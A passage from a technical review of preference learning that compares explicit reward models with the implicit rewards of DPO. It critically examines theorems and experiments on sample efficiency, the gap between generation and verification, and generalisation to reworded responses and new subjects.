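In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the two types of reward directly and identify a different disadvantage of implicit rewards, which comes from having to generate a response one token at a time.

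With unlimited data, they find no difference if both kinds of model can represent the right answer. With limited data, there is still no difference if the language model assigns probabilities to whole responses in one step:

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle}$$

Here $\psi(y)$ is a fixed vector of $d$ features, and Shi and colleagues omit the prompt to simplify the notation. The normalising total cancels between the two responses in a pair, leaving a reward difference of $\beta\langle\theta,\psi(y^+)-\psi(y^-)\rangle$. An explicit model with score $\beta\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle$ has the same difference. Training either model is therefore the same logistic regression, and gradient descent from the same starting point would give both models the same ranking of all responses, seen or unseen.

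A gap appears when the model chooses tokens in sequence. Each choice then has to account for what is likely to follow. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, neither of which earns any reward itself. After A, the reference model is equally likely to produce a token with reward +1 or −1. After B, every continuation has reward 0.

An explicit model can give A and B the same score and let the second token determine the reward. But the best language model for this reward must choose A more often than the reference model does, because after A it can favour the continuation worth +1. Its log-odds for A over B must rise by $\ln\big[(e+e^{-1})/2\big]\approx0.43$. The total implicit reward of each response is still correct up to a constant shared by all responses, but the first token's share now includes a forecast of the reward from the second.

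The forecast is the soft value function. It depends on how the reference model continues after each first token, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about responses of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with the true reward

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\langle\mathbf{w},\psi(a)\rangle+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the complete response. The explicit model needs to learn only $\mathbf{w}$ for the first token. The implicit model needs weights $\theta$ that satisfy

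$$\langle\theta,\psi(a)\rangle=\langle\mathbf{w},\psi(a)\rangle+\ln\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\,e^{\psi_1(a,b)}+\text{constant}$$

Shi and colleagues construct a case where the forecast makes $\theta$ dense, so there is no small set of features to find. To keep the proof simple, they give both models the correct weights for the second token.

### What the rates amount to

The theorem measures error as the average squared difference between the true and the learned reward differences. Leaving out constants and the allowance for unlucky samples, the rates for $n$ preference pairs are:

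- $k\ln d/n$ for an explicit model that searches for the best set of $k$ features;
- $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$ for an explicit model with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which discourages nonzero weights by charging for their total size;
- $d/n$ for the implicit model with ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting.

No other way of fitting the implicit model can improve on the order of $d/n$ once $n$ is at least about $d^2$.

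The size of the advantage depends on $k$. If 100 of 2,000 features matter, $k\ln d$ is about 760, so the first explicit method needs roughly 2.6 times fewer pairs than the implicit model. If only 10 matter, it needs about 26 times fewer. The first case is more realistic because 100 features is 5% of the total, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Yao and colleagues in which a reward model with frozen features worked well using between 4.2% and 7.5% of them.

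Searching through every set of 100 features out of 2,000 is impossible in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical alternative, the $\ell_1$ method. The $\ell_1$ rate is lower than $d/n$ only while $n$ is below $d^2/(k\ln d)$, or about 5,300 pairs in the example with 100 features. The proof that the implicit model can't achieve a rate lower than $d/n$ applies only from about $d^2$, or 4 million pairs. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the two ranges never overlap. A sharper analysis of the $\ell_1$ method might establish an advantage.

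Developers don't usually train explicit reward models with either method. Ordinary gradient descent on the vector $\mathbf{u}$ tends towards the max-margin separator, which is generally not sparse. The theorem therefore shows that an explicit model can exploit a sparse reward with a suitable training method, but it doesn't show that standard training does so.

The theorem also measures error on the same pairs the models trained on. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has recovered the true reward from noisy labels, but it doesn't show how the model ranks new responses. Shi and colleagues extend the separation to the quality of the final language model, but only for the two-token task.

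Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their parameterisation is specific and their estimators are tailored to the task, and they point out that Razin and colleagues use a token matrix instead. Shi and colleagues' model has a single weight vector at each position and scores a candidate token through features of the text *including* that token. Two synonyms with similar features therefore get similar scores, even if only one of them occurred in training. This cannot happen in Razin and colleagues' theorem, because each token has its own row of $\mathbf{U}$.

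The two explanations are therefore separate. When responses are one token long, there are no later tokens to forecast, so Shi and colleagues' gap disappears, but Razin and colleagues' proof of failure on unseen words still applies in full. Longer responses can have both problems. Shi and colleagues expect that the need to forecast also makes learning harder when responses are longer than two tokens, but they proved the rates only for two-token responses.

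Their experiment on sample size can't distinguish between the explanations. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, labelled for either the better or the safer response. With the same training settings, the explicit model had the advantage as the number of pairs shrank. But the implicit model used an ordinary unembedding matrix, so it had to both predict the rest of the response and learn a separate row for every token.

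### Counting parameters

A simpler argument is that the implicit model should need more data because $\mathbf{U}$ gives it far more parameters to estimate. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), Nika and colleagues derived bounds that depend on how many parameters are estimated, for linear rewards and language models whose log-probabilities are linear apart from normalisation. They bounded how far the final language model falls short of the best one, not how well either reward ranks new responses.

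Shi and colleagues summarise the results as a shortfall of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ when training goes through an explicit reward model with $d_R$ parameters, and $d_P/n$ for DPO with $d_P$ parameters. If both models have the same number of parameters, DPO has the better rate once $n$ exceeds that number. With 2,000 parameters for the explicit model and 200 million for the implicit one, as in the earlier example of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, DPO would need more than 20 trillion pairs to have the better rate.

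This calculation doesn't predict how real reward models will generalise. It ignores constants, and Im and Li's theorem shows that an implicit model can generalise well from limited data when the prompts have a simple structure, despite the size of $\mathbf{U}$. The comparison also changes if the true reward isn't linear. Nika and colleagues found that training through an explicit reward model then adds a constant error.

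The theorems make different assumptions and test different things, so their conclusions can all be true at once:

| Theorem | What is fixed | What training changes | What is unseen at test | How sample size enters | Which model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Hidden representations; one-token training responses | $\mathbf{u}$ in the explicit model, $\mathbf{U}$ in the implicit one | Both response tokens; prompts may be old or new | It doesn't: the implicit model ties on unseen tokens after any number of pairs | Explicit, if the max-margin separator ranks most of the test pairs correctly |
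| Im and Li | Hidden representations; one pair of one-token responses per cluster | $\mathbf{U}$ | Prompts, drawn from the training clusters | Error of at most $2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$, with $Q$ samples per cluster | Neither: it covers only the implicit model, which generalises |
| Shi and colleagues | Features; correct weights for the second token | Weights for the first token | Nothing: it measures error on the training pairs | Error of order $k\ln d/n$ for the explicit model with a feature search, $d/n$ for the implicit one | Explicit, if the reward is sparse and the training method exploits this |
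| *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* | Features | Weights of a linear reward or a loglinear language model | Not a ranking test: it measures the final language model | Shortfall of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ with an explicit reward model, $d_P/n$ with DPO | Either, depending on the parameter counts and $n$ |

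## Is the gap due to generation being harder than verification?

Shi and colleagues' forecast is a precise version of an older suspicion that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, but an implicit one is also a language model and can raise a response's reward only by making that response more probable. This looks like an extra burden in subjects like mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation–verification gap.

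Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *RLHF Workflow* that reward models usually generalise better than the language models they train. They offered this as an explanation for why language models improve when a reward model labels extra training data for them, but did not test it.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) has a similar central hypothesis, that when preference data is limited, a model can learn to assess responses more easily than it can learn to produce them. One experiment compared two methods on the same 50,000 preference pairs. Plain DPO trained directly on the pairs. The other method first fitted an explicit reward model to them, then sampled new responses, had the reward model label these, and ran DPO on the result. This second method did better on all four test tasks. When the task was to use as many different nouns as possible in 50 tokens, it averaged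 33.2 nouns, compared with 12 for plain DPO.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the second method uses both a separate reward model and fresh samples. It also measures how well the final language models write, not how accurately either reward ranks responses.

A 2025 workshop paper, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, applies this idea directly to implicit rewards. It argues that DPO generalises worse because it learns generation instead of discrimination, and that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model. It also attributes the problem to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, which make learning inefficient. It proposes removing the softmax (or its logarithm) from the implicit reward.

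An improvement from this remedy would not show that generation was the problem, because the remedy has two effects and either could raise accuracy. A sum of raw token scores doesn't have to describe a probability distribution, so the reward model no longer has to work as a generator. The change also removes the negative token coefficients from the one-step formula. With fixed representations, the coefficient becomes one for matching tokens and zero for all others, so "happily" no longer loses reward when "gladly" gains it.

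### Why the same information can be harder to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for the hypothesis. Every reward has a best language model, and every language model has an implicit reward, so in principle one can learn either and convert it into the other. The paper's starting puzzle is why it should then matter which one training works with.

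They answer that computing a language model's implicit reward is easy because it only takes a logarithm, but finding the best language model for a given reward is harder because it requires solving a planning problem, as in Shi and colleagues' two-token example. An implicit reward model therefore has to learn the result of the planning from preference data, while an explicit reward model can learn the reward and leave the planning for later.

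A Hamiltonian cycle is a tour that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed tour means confirming that every vertex appears once and every step follows an edge. A language model writing a tour also has to avoid early steps that lead to a dead end much later. If the implicit reward model needs this foresight and the explicit one does not, the implicit model should need more examples.

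### How little generation a correct ranking requires

Razin and colleagues dispute the premise that an implicit reward model must learn to generate. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if, for every prompt, it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward model can do this while the total probability of correct responses rises by at most a constant factor:

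$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of correct responses to the prompt $x$. The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and dividing everything by the new total $Z(x)$. Every correct response then has reward $\delta-\beta\ln Z(x)$ and every incorrect one has $-\beta\ln Z(x)$, so the difference is exactly $\delta$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, dividing by it reduces the gain in the probability of correct responses.

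The factor depends heavily on the margin. The table uses $\beta=0.01$, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, and a reference model that answers correctly once in a million attempts. The second column gives the Bradley–Terry probability that a correct response is preferred to an incorrect one.

| Margin $\delta$ | Predicted preference | Factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ | Probability of a correct response |
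|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.02% | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 490 million | 99.8% |

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a margin of 0.001 is enough for a perfect result. At that margin, the language model answers almost as badly as it did before training. But at a margin of 0.2, which is still a weak preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, the constructed model nearly always answers correctly.

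No other construction could avoid this. If every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, the ratio of each correct response's probability to its probability under the reference model must be at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the same ratio for any incorrect response. Summing over all responses shows that the odds of generating a correct answer must rise by at least that factor. So a language model that verifies with a wide margin over *all* wrong answers must also become a better generator, and the theorem is reassuring only for narrow margins or for tasks where the reference model almost never succeeds.

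Razin and colleagues focus mainly on such tasks. They call a model an efficient generator if its probability of answering correctly shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in prompt length. They prove as a corollary that if the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit verifier need not be one either. For example, if the chance of success halves with every extra token in the prompt, a factor of 22,000 offsets only about 14 tokens.

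The theorem also shows only that a suitable probability distribution exists. It doesn't show that a network can represent that distribution or that gradient descent will find it. At a margin of 0.02, the loss on a pair is 0.683, barely below its starting value of 0.693, so training would keep increasing the margin.

Nor does the construction remove the need for foresight. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the reference model, continuing from a partial response $s$, ends up with a correct answer. In the constructed model, the probability of the next token $a$ is

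$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{1+(e^{\delta/\beta}-1)\,q(s,a)}{1+(e^{\delta/\beta}-1)\,q(s)}$$

To compute this exactly, a network would have to work out how likely each partial tour is to end well, the kind of forecast Shi and colleagues identified. But a verifier only has to put total scores in the right order, so a network could use a cruder rule.

In practice, training requires even less than the theorem's definition of a verifier. The loss compares one chosen response with one rejected response, and a model can lower it while moving probability to responses that appear in no pair. The experiments on likelihood displacement showed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response. A reward model can therefore rank every test pair correctly, by a wide margin, without producing good answers.

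### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

To see what training does in practice, Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a graph with 10 vertices. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that did not. To make sure each graph had such a cycle, they started with the edges of a random one, then added each remaining possible edge with probability 0.2.

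They trained all the weights of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 15 passes over 1,000 examples. The results below are averages over three random seeds.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 200 test examples | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct tours generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit models were nearly perfect at telling tours from non-tours but never wrote a tour. They beat the explicit models by fewer than three of the 200 test examples, which is best treated as a tie. Razin and colleagues got similar results with 8 or 12 vertices, with sparser and denser graphs, and with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

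As a hypothetical example of how an implicit model might do this, suppose training doubled the probability of each step that follows an edge and barely changed the others. A tour of 10 vertices has nine written steps, so its probability would rise 512-fold, while an ordering with only four valid steps would gain a factor of 16. With $\beta=0.01$, the tour's reward would be about 0.035 higher than the other ordering's, which is enough to rank the pair correctly. But if the tour's probability started at one in 100 million, it would still be only about one in 200,000 after training.

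The zero in the table rules out a competent generator, but not a large relative improvement in the success rate. Razin and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, which makes 1,200 attempts for each trained model and 3,600 over the three seeds. If the attempts are independent, zero successes in 3,600 means the average success rate is below about 0.08%, with 95% confidence.

If a graph has only one tour, there are 20 correct ways to write it (10 starting points and two directions) among 3,628,800 orderings of the vertices. Random guessing would then succeed about once in 181,000 attempts. A model 50 times better than that would still have more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 3,600 attempts. Adding up the model's probabilities for known correct orderings would be a more sensitive test of whether training had raised them at all.

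The verification task may also be fairly easy. These graphs have on average 17 of 45 possible edges, so if the rejected orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would use a missing edge. A reward model could then do well by checking only some of the steps. Rejected tours with a single missing edge would be a harder test.

Razin and colleagues chose this problem because, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find Hamiltonian cycles in general, whereas checking them is quick. That result is about how difficulty grows with graph size, and an ordinary program can solve a 10-vertex graph by trying every tour. But the experiment only requires that Pythia-1B couldn't generate the tours, and its score of zero is good evidence that it couldn't.

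The number of training examples also limits what the experiment can show, because both types of reward model reached at least 98% accuracy with 1,000 pairs, leaving little room for a difference between them. The experiment contradicts the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate before it can verify, but the implicit model may still need more examples to reach the same accuracy. Testing that would require a comparison on smaller training sets.

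### Swamy and colleagues' evidence on trained policies

Here, a policy is a language model trained to earn reward. Swamy and colleagues mainly want to explain why policies trained in two stages, first fitting an explicit reward model and then using reinforcement learning, usually outperform policies trained directly on the preference pairs.

Training an explicit reward model and then optimising a policy against it provably gives the same policy as DPO if the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the implicit one. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a policy class that contains the best-fitting model. Sampling from the policy doesn't add information about human preferences, because the reward model that labels the samples was trained on the same preference pairs.

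In experiments, however, the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting both routes from the same network and optimising both with DPO. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the explicit reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-ranked as a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the summaries from the two-stage route to be better. One round of this training even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the original pairs.

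They looked at several explanations for the two-stage method's advantage over DPO. Adding more prompts, which nearly tripled the data for the second stage, barely helped. Using a narrower set of training responses did not remove the advantage either. They prefer the explanation that the reward for a good summary is simpler than the policy that writes one. On this account, training finds a simple reward with few examples, and the second stage only has to consider the policies that are best for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

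This predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

- In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so there was almost nothing to plan. The two-stage route improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. To judge by this measure, a model would need to know the reference summary, and then it could simply write that out. The two-stage route gave no improvement, although a second pass of DPO did slightly, so the scores had not hit a ceiling.

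Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. The two-word test also changed the source of the data, since GPT-4o wrote the summaries, ranked them and judged the outcome. Summaries this short may also leave little to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the explicit reward model may have learned ROUGE-L badly, and a poor reward model would not help a policy however hard the summaries are to write.

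The evidence that summaries are easy to judge is indirect. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This could mean that the reward is simple, or that the training data limited all the reward models equally.

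They also varied the number of preference pairs and found a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points in win rate. The hypothesis predicts that the advantage vanishes with unlimited data, but not how much data this would take, so either a constant or a shrinking advantage would have been consistent with it.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a different explanation for the shortfall of DPO policies. If the network can't represent any policy that corresponds to the true reward, DPO fits the wrong kind of model to the data. The paper shows that this can lower the policy's reward, reverse the order of preferences, and make the outcome depend strongly on which pairs are in the dataset. This can happen even when writing is no harder than judging. It requires only a limited policy class, a case the equivalence proof excludes by assumption.

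### From writing to ranking

Swamy and colleagues also apply their explanation to ranking. They tested three reward models built on the same network on held-out pairs from the summarisation data: an explicit one, an implicit one trained without a reference model, and an ordinary implicit one trained with DPO. The explicit model was the most accurate and the DPO model the least. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many sampled summaries.

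One explanation for the explicit model's lead is that the implicit model has to learn to generate responses, which is more complex than learning to judge them. Something else must contribute to the DPO model's further drop below the implicit model without a reference, since both are language models with the same need to plan.

The two-word and ROUGE-L tests measured only the quality of policies, so they do not show whether the implicit model's disadvantage in ranking also disappeared. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why DPO policies fall short, but reject it as an explanation for the difference in accuracy. The Hamiltonian-cycle test supports their view, because generating a cycle is much harder than verifying one, yet the explicit model was no more accurate than the implicit one.

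Conversely, Razin and colleagues' theorem on unseen words applies even to one-word answers, which need no planning. Difficulty of generation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an accuracy gap, although the evidence is limited to a single synthetic task for the first claim and a simplified theorem for the second.

Researchers could test both explanations in a trained network with a version of the two-word experiment, by training both types of reward model on two-word summaries and comparing their accuracy on summaries made of new words. If the difficulty of generation causes the gap, the two types should be about equally accurate, but if the implicit model depends on particular tokens, the explicit model should be more accurate.

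## Experiments with reworded responses and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ran only a simpler version of that test. They trained both types of reward model on a few fixed answers and then reworded those answers.

Each prompt asks whether a language model agrees with a statement. The statements come from the agreeableness part of Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 of them. Razin and colleagues sampled 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement, and gave each prompt one of each at random. For testing they also wrote versions in new words:

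| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", then "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", then "no" or "never" |
| New wording | "My response would be", then "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", then "not really" or "nope" |

The correct response to every prompt is to agree, so a reward model can be accurate without using the statement. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four networks (Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Llama-3.2-1B with and without instruction tuning) for 50 passes over the data. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the four networks and three random seeds.

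| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training | 100 | 100 |
| Original wording | New | 100 | 100 |
| New wording | Training | 100 | 2.2 |
| New wording | New | 100 | 1.9 |

In total, the twelve implicit models ranked 480 reworded pairs on new prompts and got about nine right. New prompts alone did not reduce accuracy, as one would expect from Im and Li's theorem. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher and lower learning rates and with values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1, and got similar results.

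### Why the ranking comes out backwards

The theorem on unseen tokens predicts ties, which would give an accuracy of 50%, not 2%. A model that is wrong 98% of the time has learned to separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, but it ranks them in the wrong order.

Judging by the published phrasings, the cause may be the lower reward for opening with "My" described earlier, but Razin and colleagues did not test this. Suppose training makes "My" 1,000 times less likely as the first word and "I" 10 times less likely. With $\beta=0.01$, opening with "My" lowers the agreeing answer's reward by 0.069, and opening with "I" lowers the disagreeing answer's reward by 0.023. The rest of the agreeing answer would then need a reward 0.046 higher than the rest of the disagreeing answer for the totals to be equal.

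However, "I" also occurs in the training disagreements, in the middle of "Considering the statement, I say", so training pushes down the row for "I" in the unembedding matrix too. If the network represents that context much like the bare prompt, "I" also becomes less likely as an opening, and the handicap on "My" may be small.

The last words could also reverse the ranking, even without a problem at the start. "Certainly" is a plausible alternative to "yes" and "sure", so it may lose probability when they gain it, just as "happily" lost probability to "gladly" in the earlier example. Similarly, "nope" may gain probability when training lowers that of "no".

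Swapping the openings would distinguish the two causes. If the reworded agreements began with "I" and the reworded disagreements with "My", a model misled by openings should score far above 2%, while one misled by endings should still score poorly.

The experiment also uses very few different sentences. Two reworded agreements and two reworded disagreements make four pairs, all with the same two openings, so a single misleading word can reverse all four, however many prompts there are. The experiment shows that an implicit model can fit its training data perfectly and still rank reworded answers backwards. But the 2% is not an estimate of how implicit models do on paraphrases in general, and the explicit models' 100% comes from the same four easy pairs.

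### Matched training on chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues' larger experiment uses realistic responses. They started from six instruction-tuned networks with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families. In the chat setting they trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and in the maths setting on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They excluded examples with a prompt or response longer than 512 tokens.

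Both types of reward model had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes (five), and training changed all their weights. Both reached over 99.3% accuracy on the training data. The matched settings remove the main weakness of Lin and colleagues' comparison, in which learning rates and numbers of passes differed between the two types.

Every test set has 200 pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over networks, seeds and the test sets in each category.

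| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The averages conceal large differences between test sets:

| Test set | Chat-trained explicit | Chat-trained implicit | Maths-trained explicit | Maths-trained implicit |
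|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues tested six networks with three seeds each, giving 18 head-to-head comparisons on each test set, and counted a difference of up to one point as a tie. After chat training, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on both the ordinary UltraFeedback responses and the paraphrases, so the result holds for every network they tried. The comparisons are not independent, though, because they all use the same 200 test pairs.

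The implicit models already trail by more than ten points on ordinary held-out data, even though the theory concerns new words. Razin and colleagues explain this by likening a held-out pair to a token-level shift, since it has the same kind of content as the training pairs but different wording. In the maths setting, both types of model score so close to 100% on held-out data that a difference could hardly show.

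### How much harm rewording does

If dependence on particular words causes the gap, more rewording should widen it. The chat results can test this because the original, paraphrased and translated test sets contain the same 200 pairs. The figures below are percentage points, calculated from the table above.

| Change to the responses | Explicit loses | Implicit loses | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
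| None | – | – | 10.6 |
| Paraphrased | 6.5 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| French | 10.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The implicit models are less accurate than the explicit ones in every row, but mostly because they were less accurate to begin with. Paraphrasing the responses hardly changed the gap, and translating them narrowed it.

A model with accuracy near 50% has less room to fall, so the losses can also be measured as a share of each type's lead over guessing. Paraphrasing removes 46% of the implicit type's lead and 26% of the explicit type's. Translation into French still affects the implicit type less, removing 21% of its lead and 42% of the explicit type's.

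The one-step formula may explain why paraphrases hurt implicit models more than translations do. English synonyms compete for probability with the words in the training responses. A French word has almost no probability in the middle of an English sentence, and its token coefficient is close to zero. The results fit this explanation, but Razin and colleagues did not measure the coefficients in this experiment. The explicit models' larger losses could occur because representations in networks of this size match poorly across languages.

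Some of the accuracy lost under paraphrasing may come from the paraphrases rather than the reward models. GPT-4.1 rewrote each response without seeing the prompt, under instructions to keep the meaning and avoid the original wording. Razin and colleagues read 40 paraphrases and judged 39 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of all 400 as doubtful. Those checks compare meanings, so they don't establish that the chosen response is still the better one. GPT-4.1 could easily have improved a clumsy rejected response while rewriting it, which would lower the accuracy of both types of reward model without favouring either.

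The explicit models' strongest result is a 47-point lead over the implicit models on RewardBench's maths pairs after maths training. But this is one test set, and calling it a token-level shift is a judgement, because it comes from a different benchmark and may differ from RewardMATH in more than wording. The explicit models also scored higher on it than on their own held-out data. Networks with a few billion parameters are unlikely to have checked the mathematics that reliably after 1,000 examples, so the correct solutions in both datasets probably share some easily detected feature, such as their layout. If so, the explicit models kept using that feature on the new test set and the implicit ones did not.

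### Where the implicit models win

The implicit type also has its largest advantage on the same RewardBench maths pairs. After chat training, it scored 73.7% on them, while the explicit type scored 51.3%, about the same as guessing. This test set accounts for three quarters of the implicit type's ten-point average lead on new subjects, and code accounts for most of the rest. On the other maths test, RewardMATH, both types scored just over 59%, so the results don't show that implicit models generalise better from chat to mathematics in general.

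Solution length could explain the difference between the two maths tests. DPO often lowers the probability even of chosen responses. If training made most tokens in a solution slightly less probable, the longer of two solutions would tend to get the lower reward, whatever it contained. A test set in which the wrong solutions are usually longer would then make the implicit model look better at judging solutions than it is. Razin and colleagues don't report the lengths, so this is only a possibility.

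The lead on code is more consistent. Implicit reward models were ahead by 7.6 points after chat training and 13.6 after maths training, and they scored higher in 29 of the 36 comparisons, with five ties. A plausible reason is that a faulty program can be almost identical to the correct one. The tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both implicit rewards, so the ranking depends only on the altered token and what follows. An explicit reward model has to detect the fault from a vector that summarises the whole program.

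Razin and colleagues' measurements of the reward margin fit the idea that the programs are near copies. They divided each margin by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set. Two unrelated scores from a bell-shaped distribution would differ by about 1.1 on this scale. On the chat and maths tests the average for chat-trained models was between 0.7 and 1.1, but on code it was 0.41 for explicit models and 0.32 for implicit ones. (The explicit type had wider margins on every test set, which matters for later training.)

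Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for implicit models on *RM-Bench*, where the wrong answer contains only a subtle error. To rule out differences in training data, they compared models from the Tülu 2.5 series trained on the same preference datasets. The DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts, which scored 60.1% after training on Anthropic's HH data, 56.9% on StackExchange, 54.1% on Nectar and 52.2% on Chatbot Arena conversations. Lin and colleagues' results on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which also includes subtly wrong answers, are less favourable to implicit models. Their implicit model led by seven points after training on HH and by under two after training on Arena, but trailed by more than seven after training on UltraFeedback.

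Little can be concluded from the maths-trained models' results on chat. All eight averages lie between 43% and 49%, within the usual range for guessing on 200 pairs. Neither type of model had learned anything useful about chat, so it hardly matters which was closer to 50%. The overall domain-shift figures for maths training, 50.5% and 51.7%, combine these chat results with the results on code, which was the only informative test.

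### Generative verifiers

Razin and colleagues also trained generative verifiers in both settings. In the agreement experiment, these ranked the reworded answers perfectly, like the explicit models. In the matched experiment they scored as follows:

| Test set | Chat-trained verifier | Maths-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 71.4 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 66.7 | 53.0 |
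| UltraFeedback, French | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 67.2 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | 56.5 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench maths | 49.7 | 91.8 |
| RewardBench code | 78.6 | 64.5 |

After chat training, the verifiers were less accurate than the explicit models on the original responses, but their accuracy fell only four to five points when the wording or language changed. As a result, they were slightly more accurate than the explicit models on both translations. They also shared the explicit models' weaknesses. On RewardBench maths they were at chance after chat training, and on code they were less accurate than the implicit models in both settings.

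The verifiers' results help narrow down the cause. A verifier keeps the unembedding matrix, so good results on reworded responses don't require removing it or adding a new output layer. This comparison is less controlled than the one between explicit and implicit models, because verifiers train with a different loss. It also doesn't separate two possible causes. Unlike an implicit model, a verifier doesn't use the response's own tokens to select rows of the matrix, and it computes its score only after the response is complete.

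### Two other explanations

An implicit reward uses the hidden representation at every position in the response, including early ones that cover only part of the answer, and these might make it less accurate. To test this, Razin and colleagues applied an explicit model's output layer to the average of the representations at all positions instead of the last one. The altered model behaved much like the ordinary explicit one. It generalised better than the implicit models to reworded responses, but no better than they did to new subjects.

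This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many of the averaged representations come from late in the response and cover most of its content. Razin and colleagues point out that partial representations could still do harm in tasks where the final token reverses the meaning.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) also suggests that the early part of a response is informative. On a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, implicit rewards calculated from only the opening of each response agreed well with the preference labels, and agreement improved as more of the response was included. Truncating the training responses also made little difference to the performance of DPO models. However, an early signal can be superficial. For example, a reward model that penalised answers opening with "My" would be using an early signal, but it would stop working well once the answers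 were reworded.

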